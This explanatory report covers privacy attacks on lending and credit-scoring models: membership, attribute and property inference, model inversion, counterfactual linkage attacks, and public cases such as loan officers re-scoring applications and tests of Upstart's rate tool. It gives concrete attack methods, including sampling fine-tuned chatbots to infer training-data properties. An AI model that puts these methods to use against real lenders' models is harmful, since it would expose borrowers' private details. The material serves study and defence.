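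Carlini and colleagues solve this by testing each person separately. They train some shadow models with the person's record and some without it, and check which group the target's answer for that person fits better. They measure each answer as ln(p / (1 − p)), which is z in the fictional lender's formula. Suppose z for an applicant averages 0.1 in the models without the record and 0.7 in those with it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the lender's simulator shows 69%, z is 0.8, which is about 400 times as likely if the applicant's record was used in training than if it wasn't.

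With 256 shadow models, this attack identified 8.4% of members on the ten-category photographs and 27.6% on the 100-category photographs, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The simple attack identified none on either set. Carlini and colleagues did not focus on tabular data, and they consider the shopping and hospital datasets too simple to support general conclusions. That judgment weakens the tabular evidence from Shokri and colleagues and from Choquette-Choo and colleagues.

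Unusual records tend to be the easiest to identify because they change the model most. Removing one of thousands of borrowers with similar incomes, debts and jobs makes almost no difference, but the model's answer for a borrower unlike any other in the data may depend heavily on that borrower's record. One earlier attack that Carlini and colleagues re-tested looked only at the 10% of photographs least similar to any others. Its average accuracy was 53.5%, lower than that of the simple attack, but it found 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that their label-only attacks also became more precise when they targeted outliers.

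In lending, the outliers might include a recent immigrant with a high salary and no credit history, or a farmer whose income varies greatly from year to year. A lender that measures only the average risk across its customers could conclude that its model is safe while these people remain exposed. Their unusual circumstances may also make them easier for an acquaintance to recognise.

*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) combines this comparison for each record with label-only access, and needs only one query per person. The attacker trains substitute models on similar data that excludes the target's record, then alters the record just enough to make those models misclassify it. The attacker then submits the altered record to the real model. If the real model still gives the original answer, its classification of that record is harder to change than that of models trained without it, which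 suggests that the record was in its training data.

For example, suppose the substitutes approve an applicant with an income of 40 but all refuse the same person at 35. If the lender's model still approves at 35, its boundary may have moved because this applicant's record was in the training data. The inference is sound only if the substitutes resemble the lender's model in other respects, because a model with a lower cut-off would approve such applicants whether or not their records were in the training data.

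OSLO identified 6.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on photographs with 100 categories, compared with 0.3% for the best earlier label-only attack. The test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so 0.1% corresponds to one false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is easier to measure, OSLO identified 18.9% and the best earlier attack 2.7%. Peng and colleagues tested only image networks. An image has thousands of pixels to adjust, whereas a loan form has a few fields whose values may be grouped into bands, so small changes might have no effect.

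### Membership inference from advice

A lender that tells refused applicants how they could be approved gives an attacker the distance to the decision boundary without any search. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) tests an attack that uses a single piece of this advice. The attacker measures the distance between a refused person's record and the nearest approved alternative that the lender suggests, and flags the person as a likely member of the training data if the distance is large. Unlike the gap attack, this does not require the attacker to know whether the person repaid.

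A stronger version also uses shadow models to estimate how far away the advice would be for a non-member. The researchers trained neural networks on 5,000 records each from Adult, the HELOC home-equity data and a set of hospital diabetes records, and gave the attacker another 5,000 records for the shadow models. They tried three ways of generating advice. The table shows the share of members that the stronger version identified at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would identify 1%.

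| Data | Advice from following the score's gradient | Advice from random search | Advice from a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1.4% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Adult | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Diabetes | 1.1% | 1.6% | No advice found |

The HELOC results are the most relevant to lending, and the best of them shows a real but modest leak. About 84% of the people flagged would be members of the training set if half of the candidates were members, but only about 5% would be if one in 100 candidates were. On Adult and the diabetes data, most results were close to guessing.

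To get the best result, the attacker also had to reverse the rule and treat nearer advice, instead of more distant advice, as the sign of membership. The generative model learns what realistic applicants look like and outputs one as its advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that these outputs lie closer to training records than to new ones. An attacker who did not know how the lender generated its advice could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

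Attackers face a similar uncertainty with generators of artificial tabular data. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) compared many attacks and found that none was best for every model and dataset. They recommend combining several attacks to reduce the risk of a poor result, since the attacker cannot know in advance which one will work.

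Pawelczyk and colleagues also attacked logistic models trained on 5,000 simulated records, with between 100 and 7,000 inputs. Attacks based on advice became more successful as the number of inputs grew, because a model with many weights can fit individual records more closely. All three real datasets had fewer than 50 inputs, and a public loan form usually has fewer still. On this evidence, advice from a small logistic scorecard would reveal much more about its weights than about the people in its training data.

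### How much this matters for a real lender

A sceptic could reasonably argue that membership inference poses little danger in lending. Many lenders use simple scorecards with few weights and thousands of training records, and the attacks did no better than guessing on the two-answer models that barely overfitted. Lenders also want to avoid overfitting because a model that predicts past loans better than future ones loses money. Standard ways to reduce it, such as regularisation, which penalises large weights, can therefore improve profits and protect privacy.

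The attacker must also already have the person's record, often including details from a credit file. A current payslip may not be enough, because the lender trained the model on the person's circumstances when they applied, possibly years ago. Someone with the complete application file may already know which lender it went to, in which case the attack reveals nothing new about an ordinary borrower.

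The argument about simple scorecards is persuasive for typical customers of a lender that uses one, but weaker for unusual customers and for lenders that use large neural networks or trees with very small leaves. The two failed attacks also date from 2016. Their results are averages, so a model could pass such a test and still expose one customer in 1,000.

Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which simple models, built to explain a more complex one, leaked more about which records were used in training than the original did. A lender that trains a simplified simulator on customer records should therefore test the simulator as well as the model behind it.

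Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of general-purpose model for tables, and their weights stay fixed. A lender would supply a set of past loans as examples each time it wanted a prediction, instead of training the model on them. *TabPATE* (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which records were among the examples. The attacks succeeded to some degree in all four settings, including one where the attacker saw only labels and could not add any records. The reassuring calculation for the logistic formula does not apply here, because the model uses the records themselves for each prediction instead of a few weights that summarise them.

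These tests require the attacker to already hold the person's record, and how much that limits the threat depends on who the attacker is. A former spouse may have old payslips and loan papers but not know about a later application to another lender. A rival lender may have the files of applicants it refused and want to know where they went next. A thief with a stolen database of financial records could use a list of one bank's likely customers to make fraudulent calls more convincing, even if the list contained many errors.

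The lender is in the best position to measure the risk. It knows who was in the training data, so it can run the strongest attacks on its own model and see which customers they identify. If they identify any, the lender can simplify the model, remove the most exposed records or use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model.

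## Experiments that recover facts about the training population

An attacker can learn facts about a lender's past borrowers as a group, such as how much they earned or what share were self-employed, without having any individual's record. If the attacker has part of someone's record, they may be able to fill in the rest. Some of these facts are stored in the model, so anyone who copies it can read them directly. The attacker has to infer others, which makes it harder to tell whether the model leaked information or the attacker could have guessed as well without it.

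### Facts stored in the model

Tramèr and colleagues point out that the edges of the bands in Amazon's models leak information about the training data, because every band holds the same number of training records. Suppose the fictional lender sorts incomes into four equally filled bands and its score jumps at 28,000, 37,000 and 52,000 euros. Then a quarter of its past borrowers earned 28,000 euros or less, half earned 37,000 or less, and a quarter earned more than 52,000. Finding all the edges and weights of a model with two inputs took 278 queries and cost three cents.

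LIME's default bin edges are statistics of the same kind, but Amazon's bands are part of the model, so withholding explanations does not hide them. The prober can still miscount the bands. If two neighbouring bands have the same weight, the score does not jump between them, and the prober would mistake four bands for three. If a lender's staff chose the bands by hand, at 20, 30 and 40 for instance, the edges reflect that choice and reveal nothing about the training population.

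BigML gave users the range, mean and standard deviation of each field without requiring any queries. A range can expose an individual, because the highest income in the data is a real person's income.

A decision tree's scores can also reveal how many past borrowers are in each leaf, because a score is usually based on the share of the leaf's training records that had the predicted outcome. If the fictional lender's tree showed 58.33% instead of 58%, the simplest matching fraction would be 7/12, which would suggest that the leaf has 12 past borrowers or a multiple of 12. BigML bases its scores on a confidence interval, which widens when a leaf has fewer records. By one common formula, the lower end of a 95% interval is 49% if 8 of 10 borrowers repaid and 71% if 80 of 100 did. A low score could therefore mean either that many of the leaf's borrowers didn't repay or that the leaf has very few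 records.

The average score of a logistic model can also reveal the share of borrowers in the training data who repaid. If the lender fits the model in the standard way, without penalising large weights, the average predicted probability of repayment across the training records equals this share. A competitor with a copy of the model and a rough idea of the lender's customers could therefore estimate it. The share may differ from the lender's real repayment rate, however. The modeller in the FDIC's manual collects equal numbers of good and bad accounts, so the estimate would be near 50% regardless of how many customers usually default.

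Some models contain training records. Kernel logistic regression calculates an applicant's score from their similarity to stored records, each with its own weight. The prober can treat the records and weights as unknowns and solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a model that recognised handwritten digits and stored 20 training images. They solved 50,000 equations, ten from each query, and recovered images that clearly resembled the stored ones.

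A second model stored all 1,257 of its training images, but the researchers ran the attack as if there were only ten. The recovered images looked like the average training image of each digit. A similar attack on a lender's model might reveal the profile of a typical defaulter rather than the record of a real one. None of the commercial services offered this type of model at the time, but the tabular foundation models described in the previous section also use past records for every prediction.

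### When advice describes a real customer

Some advice tools search the training data for the approved applicant who most resembles the refused one, and build the advice from that person's record. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022), in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, showed that the person who receives the advice may be able to identify this customer. They call this an explanation linkage attack. Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, illustrates it with a lender that refuses Lisa and finds that the nearest approved applicant is Fiona:

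| | Age | City | Income | Relationship status | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 21 | Brussels | $50,000 | Single | Refuse |
| Fiona | 24 | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Approve |

The tool shows Lisa that she would have received the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Applying these changes to her own details gives her the profile of a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. If Lisa knows that Fiona is the lender's only customer of that age and sex in Antwerp, she has learned Fiona's income. She also knows that Fiona is single, like Lisa herself, because relationship status was not among the suggested changes. An attacker can submit hundreds of invented applications rather than one real one, and each may reveal a different customer's record.

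The attack assumes that the attacker already knows the names, ages and similar details of everyone in the training data, for example from a voter list. Goethals counted how many records in several datasets had a unique combination of such details, and found 83.7% in German Credit but 3.2% in Adult. German Credit's share is higher partly because it has only 1,000 records and Goethals treated eight fields as known, including job, housing and time at the current address. Adult has nearly 49,000 records and five fields treated as known. An attacker who did not know whose records were in the data would be less certain of a match, since a combination that is unique among 1,000 customers may fit many other people.

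Goethals and colleagues propose making the advice "k-anonymous" by blurring it until it fits at least k customers. In the example, changing Fiona's age to "24 to 27" makes the advice fit three women. But the model rejects people aged 26 or 27 with Fiona's other details, so the advice would fail at two of those four ages. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested advice that fitted at least two people. In most cases the blurring protected sensitive details better but made the advice much less reliable, and one kind of attack still often succeeded against some methods.

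A tool can avoid revealing a real record by inventing a suitable applicant, but Goethals warns that some programs start from a real record and change it only slightly. Even invented applicants can resemble the training data closely enough to leak information about it. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals* (2026) reports successful membership inference from a set of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model.

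### Filling in a missing detail

Attribute inference starts with a partial record. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a linear model that suggests a first dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's background, medical history and genetic markers. They showed that an attacker who knows the right dose and the patient's other details could run the model backwards to predict the patient's genetic markers, and called this model inversion.

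1. The attacker completes the record with each possible value of the marker in turn and gets the model's suggested dose for each.
2. The attacker compares each suggestion with the patient's known dose and uses the model's typical error to calculate how likely a difference of that size is.
3. The attacker multiplies this likelihood by how common the marker is, and picks the value with the highest result.

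The attack predicted the marker almost as accurately as a linear model trained on the original patient data to predict it. The attack needs only the model's answers, but it has to try every possible value of the marker, so it suits attributes with few possible values.

Knowing whether someone repaid a loan would help an attacker much less. Suppose an attacker knows that a past borrower had an income of 40 and a debt of 10, and wants to know whether they had been in their job for one year or six. If 60% of such borrowers had been in their job for one year, always guessing one year is right 60% of the time. The fictional lender's formula gives a repayment probability of 43% after one year and 67% after six. For a borrower who repaid, the attacker compares 0.6 × 0.43, or 0.26, with 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.27, and chooses six years because the second number is slightly larger. For a borrower who defaulted,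 the attacker chooses one year. Overall, these guesses are right 61% of the time, one percentage point more than always guessing one year.

An attacker who sees the lender's answer to this person learns far more. If the simulator showed 52.5%, the borrower must have been in the job for exactly three years. Explanations can reveal just as much. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks on explanation reports that a service produced for other customers. If the fictional lender's average income were 40 and a leaked report gave income a SHAP value of −0.2, the customer's income would be 36. Both calculations work whether or not the person's record was used in training, so they threaten applicants as well as past borrowers.

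In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried the original method on decision trees that BigML users had trained on lifestyle surveys. It produced too many false alarms. Almost 60% of the time, for example, it wrongly classified a respondent as having watched pornography in the past year.

They then improved the attack by using the number of training records on each path through the tree, which BigML included in a model's downloadable description. For example, suppose an attacker knows that a past borrower had a debt of 3, had been in the job for six months and defaulted, and wants to know whether their income was above 35. In the lender's tree, the borrower could be in the leaf for low incomes and low debts or the one for higher incomes and new jobs. If the counts show that everyone in the first leaf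 repaid, the borrower must be in the second, so their income was above 35.

This reasoning works only for people whose records are in the training data. On two decision trees trained on survey data, the improved attack produced no false positives for people known to have taken part but was much less precise for others, so the counts had leaked information about the participants. A prober who can only send queries would have to work out the counts from the scores, and the scores may not contain enough information to do that.

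### Why copying the model first can save queries

Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked facial-recognition models, this time trying to recover an entire image. The attacker knows only a person's name and adjusts an image step by step to raise the model's confidence that it shows that person. They asked online workers to use the recovered image to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest model, the workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled were right almost 95% of the time. The attack worked less well on two more complex networks.

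The attack is slow through queries alone because the attacker must learn how each pixel affects the model's confidence. Tramèr and colleagues cite a figure of about 20,600 queries for one recognisable face, roughly two per pixel, and calculate that recovering all 40 people in the data would take about 800,000. They instead copied the simplest model with 41,216 queries and ran the attack on the copy, where testing a pixel requires no further queries to the original. The resulting faces looked the same as those from the original model.

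Copying the model first therefore saves queries if the attacker wants at least three faces, but it saves time only if the attacker wants about 27 or more. The direct attack takes about 24 minutes per face, while solving the equations for the copy took ten hours and sending the queries would take up to an hour more.

This method could not recover a borrower's whole record from an ordinary loan model. In the facial-recognition model, each category is one person, so the image that best fits a category looks like that person. A loan model has two categories, each with thousands of people in it. The fictional lender's highest score goes to an applicant with no debt and the highest income and longest tenure that the form accepts, which describes no real customer. However, having a copy of the model still saves queries in attribute inference. Trying five possible values of a missing detail for 10,000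 people would take 50,000 queries to the lender, or none if the attacker already has a copy.

### What an attacker could guess without the model

An attack that infers a missing detail about a person can appear successful simply because people's details are related. Statisticians use imputation to fill gaps in surveys, predicting a missing answer from the others. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that an attack reveals something about a model only if it does better than imputation. In three of the four cases they tested, several earlier attacks were less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

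In a more demanding test, they trained neural networks on 50,000 records each from Texas hospitals and from the 2019 US census. For 10,000 people in the training data, the attacker knew everything except ethnicity or race, and had to name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic (in the hospital data) or Asian (in the census data). Random picks would be right 28% of the time for the hospital data and 6% for the census data. The attacker also had some complete records of other people, which showed how the details are related. The table shows the share of the 100 picks that were right.

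| Data | Attacker's own records | Imputation alone | Imputation and the model's answers | Imputation and the model's internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| Hospital | 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| Hospital | 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |
| Census | 5,000 | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Census | 500 | 25% | 27% | 85% |
| Census | 50 | 55% | 60% | 73% |

Attackers who had 5,000 records of their own gained nothing from querying the model. Without imputation, the model's answers were no better than random picks in any test. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that query attacks rarely reveal anything that imputation would not.

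The largest exception came when the attacker had only 50 census records, all from thinly populated areas. Using the model's answers raised the share of correct picks from 42% to 63%. Someone who knows little about a lender's customers may therefore learn something about them from its model, but a rival bank with millions of similar records probably will not. Some of the gain may also reflect poor imputation. Imputation on the census data did worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that a better method could have inferred more from the records.

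The last column is based on the activity of the ten units in the network most closely related to the sensitive detail. An API does not reveal these values, and it is unknown whether the units of an ordinary surrogate would be as useful. A surrogate trained only to match decisions may compute those decisions differently.

The attacks that tried each possible ethnicity or race also needed that attribute to be one of the model's inputs. If a loan form does not ask for ethnicity, an attacker cannot test each value by querying the form, but someone with a few complete records could still look for a relationship between ethnicity and the scores.

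### Separating the population from its members

A model can reveal a missing detail because it has learned how people's details are generally related, or because it has retained something about the person's own record. Jayaraman and Evans tested which by removing records. In the hospital data, the attack on the model's internal values identified about 39 Hispanic patients per run whom imputation had confidently labelled non-Hispanic. After these patients' records were deleted and the model was retrained, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed and about 11 other patients had become exposed, so the patients' own records were evidently not the main cause.

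Differential privacy did not prevent these inferences either, even at a setting strict enough to reduce the hospital model's accuracy from 46% to 30%. It limits the effect of any one record, but the inferences came from patterns that thousands of records shared. The improved attack on the lifestyle surveys, however, worked much better for participants than for other people. A lender can make the same comparison by running an attack on past borrowers and on similar people whose records it did not use.

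Some researchers consider learning general patterns to be science, not a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans accept this if the patterns are public, but argue that a model can create a new risk by revealing patterns found only in the lender's data. A correct guess harms a person just as much when it is based on other people's records, and that person cannot prevent it by refusing to let the lender use their own.

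### Estimating the make-up of the training data

Property inference aims to recover facts only about the training population as a whole. An attacker might want to know what share of a lender's past borrowers were self-employed, which a competitor could use and the lender may prefer to keep secret. Suppose that among people with a certain income and debt, salaried borrowers repay 90% of the time and self-employed ones 60%, and that the form does not ask about employment. The model's score for these people will be close to the average of the two rates, weighted by group size. The score would be about 84% if 20% of these past borrowers were self-employed, and about 75% if half were.

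An attacker rarely knows the two rates. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes a method that learns the relationship from shadow models and needs only queries to the target. These shadow models differ in the make-up of their training data, unlike those in membership inference. Some might be trained on data with 20% self-employed borrowers, for instance, and others on data with 50%. The attacker sends the same list of applicants to all of them and trains another model to estimate the share, in this example of self-employed borrowers, from their answers. The attacker then applies that model to the lender's answers for the same list.

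The first property inference attacks, by Ateniese and colleagues, required access to the model's internals. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) credits Suri and Evans with the first formal definition and with a method that works through queries. In the original version, the attacker only has to choose between two possible values for a group's share of the training data. In a variant, the attacker tries to determine whether the group appears in the data at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) reports that earlier studies have shown this is possible too. Later researchers made the attacks stronger by adding a few records of their own to the training data, which in lending would mean taking out real loans.

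In this example, the attack should fail if salaried and self-employed people repaid equally often, because their shares would not affect the score. It should also fail if the form asked about employment, because the model could score the groups separately and their shares would matter much less. The attacker could also mistake another difference for a difference in shares. A lender whose records come from a recession would give everyone lower scores, and an attacker who trained shadow models on records from better years would wrongly infer that the lender's records contained a large share of self-employed borrowers.

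Recent work on language models has the same limit. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) tests attacks that estimate, among other things, the share of women in the data used to fine-tune medical chatbots. Its shadow-model attack requires the attacker's data to differ from the real data only in that share. For a second task, on medical diagnoses, the available data did not meet this condition, so the researchers tested only an attack that needs no shadow models.

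In that simpler attack, the attacker gives the chatbot the beginning of a patient's message and lets it write the rest. The attacker repeats this many times, labels each message as coming from a woman, a man or neither, and calculates the share of women among the messages labelled as coming from a woman or a man. If 60 of 90 such messages came from women, the estimate would be 67%. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) proposes training the language model further to defend against both kinds of attack. A lender that fine-tuned a chatbot on customers' messages could face the simpler attack, but a loan simulator does not generate imitation customers, so an attacker would need shadow models and suitable data.

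*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it reveals a general fact about a dataset rather than about a particular person. It makes an exception for training data from only one or a few people, such as health measurements stored on one phone. A lender's model rarely fits this exception, so the main danger is commercial. For example, a competitor who inferred the share of self-employed borrowers would learn which market the lender serves without identifying anyone in it.

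### Borrowers are not the same as applicants

These inferences describe the people in the training data, who are mainly applicants the lender accepted. If the fictional lender used to refuse everyone with an income below 25, the prober could not tell from the lowest edge of its income bands how many poorer people had applied. If the training data also include refused applicants, the prober recovers the lender's assumptions about them as well as facts.

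A journalist or regulator who wants to use property inference to look for discrimination needs more than the makeup of a lender's past borrowers. Suppose the attack correctly finds that 40% of them were women. The lender may have received 1,000 applications each from women and men and accepted 400 women and 600 men. Or it may have received 800 from women and 1,200 from men and accepted half of each. Both histories produce the same share, so the journalist or regulator would need to know who applied or test the simulator with matched applicants.

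## Evidence from lenders and credit bureaus in operation

Researchers ran nearly all the experiments described so far on models they had trained themselves. Lenders rarely disclose who queries their models or why, but a few cases have become public. In the best documented case, the bank's own employees sent the repeated queries.

### Loan officers who scored the same applicant again

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 and refused anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. The officer could not overrule a refusal but could change the details and request a new rating. The researchers call each request a scoring trial,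 which in the terms used for public simulators is a query with score access.

The officers had good reason to try again. A bonus could add up to 25% to their fixed salary, and it depended on the loans they made and not on whether the borrowers repaid. The bank also ranked the officers against each other at least once a week.

The 242,011 applications produced 442,255 trials, or 1.83 each on average. At least half of the applications had only one trial, but one had 69. The paper gives the full record of a loan of 4,000 euros from the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the bank accepted ratings of 11 or better:

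| Time | Monthly income (euros) | Liabilities (euros) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | System refused |
| 4:14 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | System refused |
| 4:15 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4:15 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | System refused |
| 4:16 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

In 13 minutes, the officer learned that this applicant would pass with liabilities of 10,000 euros but not with 19,000. Four more steps of bisection would have located the threshold to within 600 euros, but the officer didn't need that precision. Berg and colleagues conclude that the officer was clearly not correcting a typing error by entering the final figure of 10,000 euros.

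A change in the bank's policy showed how common the behaviour was. Until the end of 2008, the bank accepted ratings of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009, worried about the economy, it tightened the cut-off to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The table shows the average number of trials per application, by first rating.

| First rating | Trials with the cut-off at 14 | Trials with the cut-off at 11 |
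|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15 under the old policy, and between 11 and 12 under the new one. Applicants who first scored 15 were now four ratings away from approval instead of one, and officers ran fewer trials for them. Nothing else about the ratings or the bonuses changed during the period, so the position of the cut-off almost certainly caused the extra trials. About 16% of the applications that failed at first passed by the last trial.

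Officers might have been correcting honest mistakes, and would naturally check a refused application more carefully, so the researchers looked at which loans defaulted. Among loans accepted at a rating of exactly 11 after the change, 10.1% of those with more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. There was almost no difference at a rating of 9, where officers did not need to alter an application to get it accepted. Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation in trials (about 1.6) was associated with 10 to 15% more defaults according to the paper's introduction, and 12 to 16% according to its detailed results.

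Some of the gap at the cut-off could arise without dishonesty, because an application that only just reaches a rating of 11 after an honest correction is probably weaker than the average loan with that rating. But other results are harder to explain this way. Defaults were more common when the trials followed each other quickly, which suggests that officers were not stopping to check documents. They were also more common when the officer had lowered the applicant's costs or liabilities, which an officer can do by leaving something out, whereas a higher income needs a payslip. The first rating also predicted defaults better than the change in rating did, so the system's original answer was usually the better one.

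The officers could change only part of what the model used. The rating combined a score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, with the bank's own scores for the applicant's background, accounts, past loans and finances. Between the first trial and the last, the financial score rose significantly for applications that had failed at first, while the SCHUFA score barely changed. Officers also made fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account records that officers could not change. Users likewise cannot change the inputs that a public simulator takes from a credit file.

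The bank could have noticed all this much earlier, because one risk-management system stored every trial. But most officers did not know this, and the risk managers had rarely used the system. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application and deleted the rest, so any model later trained on those records would learn from the 10,000 euros of liabilities, not the 23,000.

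The journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) reports similar behaviour in lending to small firms. Loan officers proposed inflated ratings when a colleague had to approve them, and the colleagues expected this and partly reversed it. More experienced officers inflated the inputs that were least likely to be corrected.

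The evidence from the European bank is strong because it covers every application, includes a change in the cut-off and follows the loans afterwards. But it shows people searching for the decision boundary one applicant at a time, not extracting the model. An officer who wanted one loan approved had no reason to work out the model's weights. The officers were also trained staff using an internal system, not members of the public using an online form.

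### Fictional graduates and their loan quotes

Outsiders can also query a lender to find out how it treats different people. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US non-profit, tested the public rate tool of Upstart, an online lending platform that considered applicants' education as well as their finances. The tester posed as a 24-year-old analyst in New York with a bachelor's degree, an income of $50,000, savings of $5,000 and five months in the job, who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. According to KPBS's *Graduates Of Historically Black Colleges May Be Paying More For Loans* (2020), the group applied dozens of times and changed only the college.

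The report highlights three of the colleges. Howard is a historically Black university, and most students at New Mexico State's Las Cruces campus are Hispanic. For a five-year loan, Upstart's tool gave these quotes:

| College | Annual rate | Fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

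The Center calculated that the Howard graduate would pay $3,499 more than the graduate of New York University (NYU). For a three-year loan, the same comparison gave totals of $35,676 and $35,093, a gap of $583. The effect of one input can therefore depend heavily on the others, and a tester who had asked only about three-year loans would have reported a much smaller gap.

The report also compared two student loans from Wells Fargo and found that a community-college student would pay $1,134 more on a loan of $10,000. This is weaker evidence about a model, because Wells Fargo's tool returned a range of rates for each of two separate products and the Center used the averages. At the top of the ranges, the community-college loan cost slightly less in total, because borrowers repaid it over 12 years instead of 15.

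Upstart rejected the findings. Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, told NPR (republished by KPBS) that contrived applicants did not reflect the real world and that the company had tested for bias over millions of real ones. Its co-founder, Paul Gu, said that Howard students were 46% more likely to get a loan through Upstart than from a traditional lender, and at rates 18% lower, according to Banking Dive (2020). Both statements could be true without contradicting the test, because a Howard graduate might do better at Upstart than at a bank and still pay Upstart more than an otherwise identical NYU graduate would.

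Upstart's head of communications raised a more damaging objection, reported in Latin Post (2020), that the rates differed because the applications had different credit reports behind them. If so, the applicants differed in more than their college, and the comparison does not isolate the college's effect. The Center stood by its results. Submitting an identical application several times would show how much the quotes vary for reasons other than the college.

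Upstart later wrote to a group of US senators that it sorted colleges into groups by their students' average admission-test scores, as Welbeck and Kaufman (2020) of the Student Borrower Protection Center report. The model therefore used the applicant's college, which makes the college effect more plausible. This does not prove that the college caused the whole $3,499 gap, but it shows that a few queries can point towards an undisclosed part of a model. If the group were the only thing about a college that affected the price, all the colleges in a group would receive the same quote, and one query per college would reveal most of the grouping.

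In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to examine Upstart's lending model from the inside. The firm's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024), found no evidence that any single input served as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. The firm warned that its method could miss stand-ins that the model forms by combining several inputs.

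The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often. It treated a gap as large enough to matter if one group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's. The monitor identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced the gap and whose accuracy was within the original's margin of uncertainty. Upstart argued that adopting models by this standard would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate, and the two sides never resolved the dispute.

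The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024) says that the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no disparities in prices, which were the subject of the 2020 test. Relman Colfax itself reported some differences in the rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its threshold.

These findings neither confirm nor refute the original test. Relman Colfax explicitly takes no position on it, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitoring began, grouping colleges by graduates' average income instead of by test scores. Upstart also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group were equal, on average, to the others.

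The two studies also measured different things. The Center changed one input and held the rest constant, which measures how that input affects the model's output for one invented person. The monitor compared outcomes across applicants, whose incomes, debts and credit histories also differ. A model can set higher prices for Howard graduates without producing a large racial gap in prices overall, since few applicants went to Howard. It can also produce a racial gap in approvals without using college as an input. An outsider with a public rate tool can make only the first kind of measurement, unless they also know who applies.

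### Reconstructing SCHUFA's secret score

In Germany, campaigners tried to reverse-engineer a credit score without sending artificial queries. The Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch started the OpenSCHUFA project in early 2018, asking people to request their free reports from the credit bureau SCHUFA and donate them. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA but only about 3,000 donated reports.

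SCHUFA mailed the reports as printouts, so donors had to photograph and upload them before journalists could extract the text with software. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019), the project had not collected email addresses, to protect donors' privacy, so it could not remind donors to upload reports that arrived weeks later.

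Data journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the reports. They found that older people, women and people who rarely moved tended to score better. Some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held nothing negative about them. SCHUFA had at most three pieces of information on almost a quarter of the donors, yet it printed their scores to two decimal places. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* describes one case in which two versions of the same person's score differed by up to 10%.

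The project could not recover the formula from 3,000 reports, or even determine whether SCHUFA counted age, sex and house moves separately or in combination. SCHUFA used logistic regression, and its old method drew on about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. If each report had listed all 250 as the model used them, together with an exact score, about 251 sufficiently different reports would have been enough to solve for the weights.

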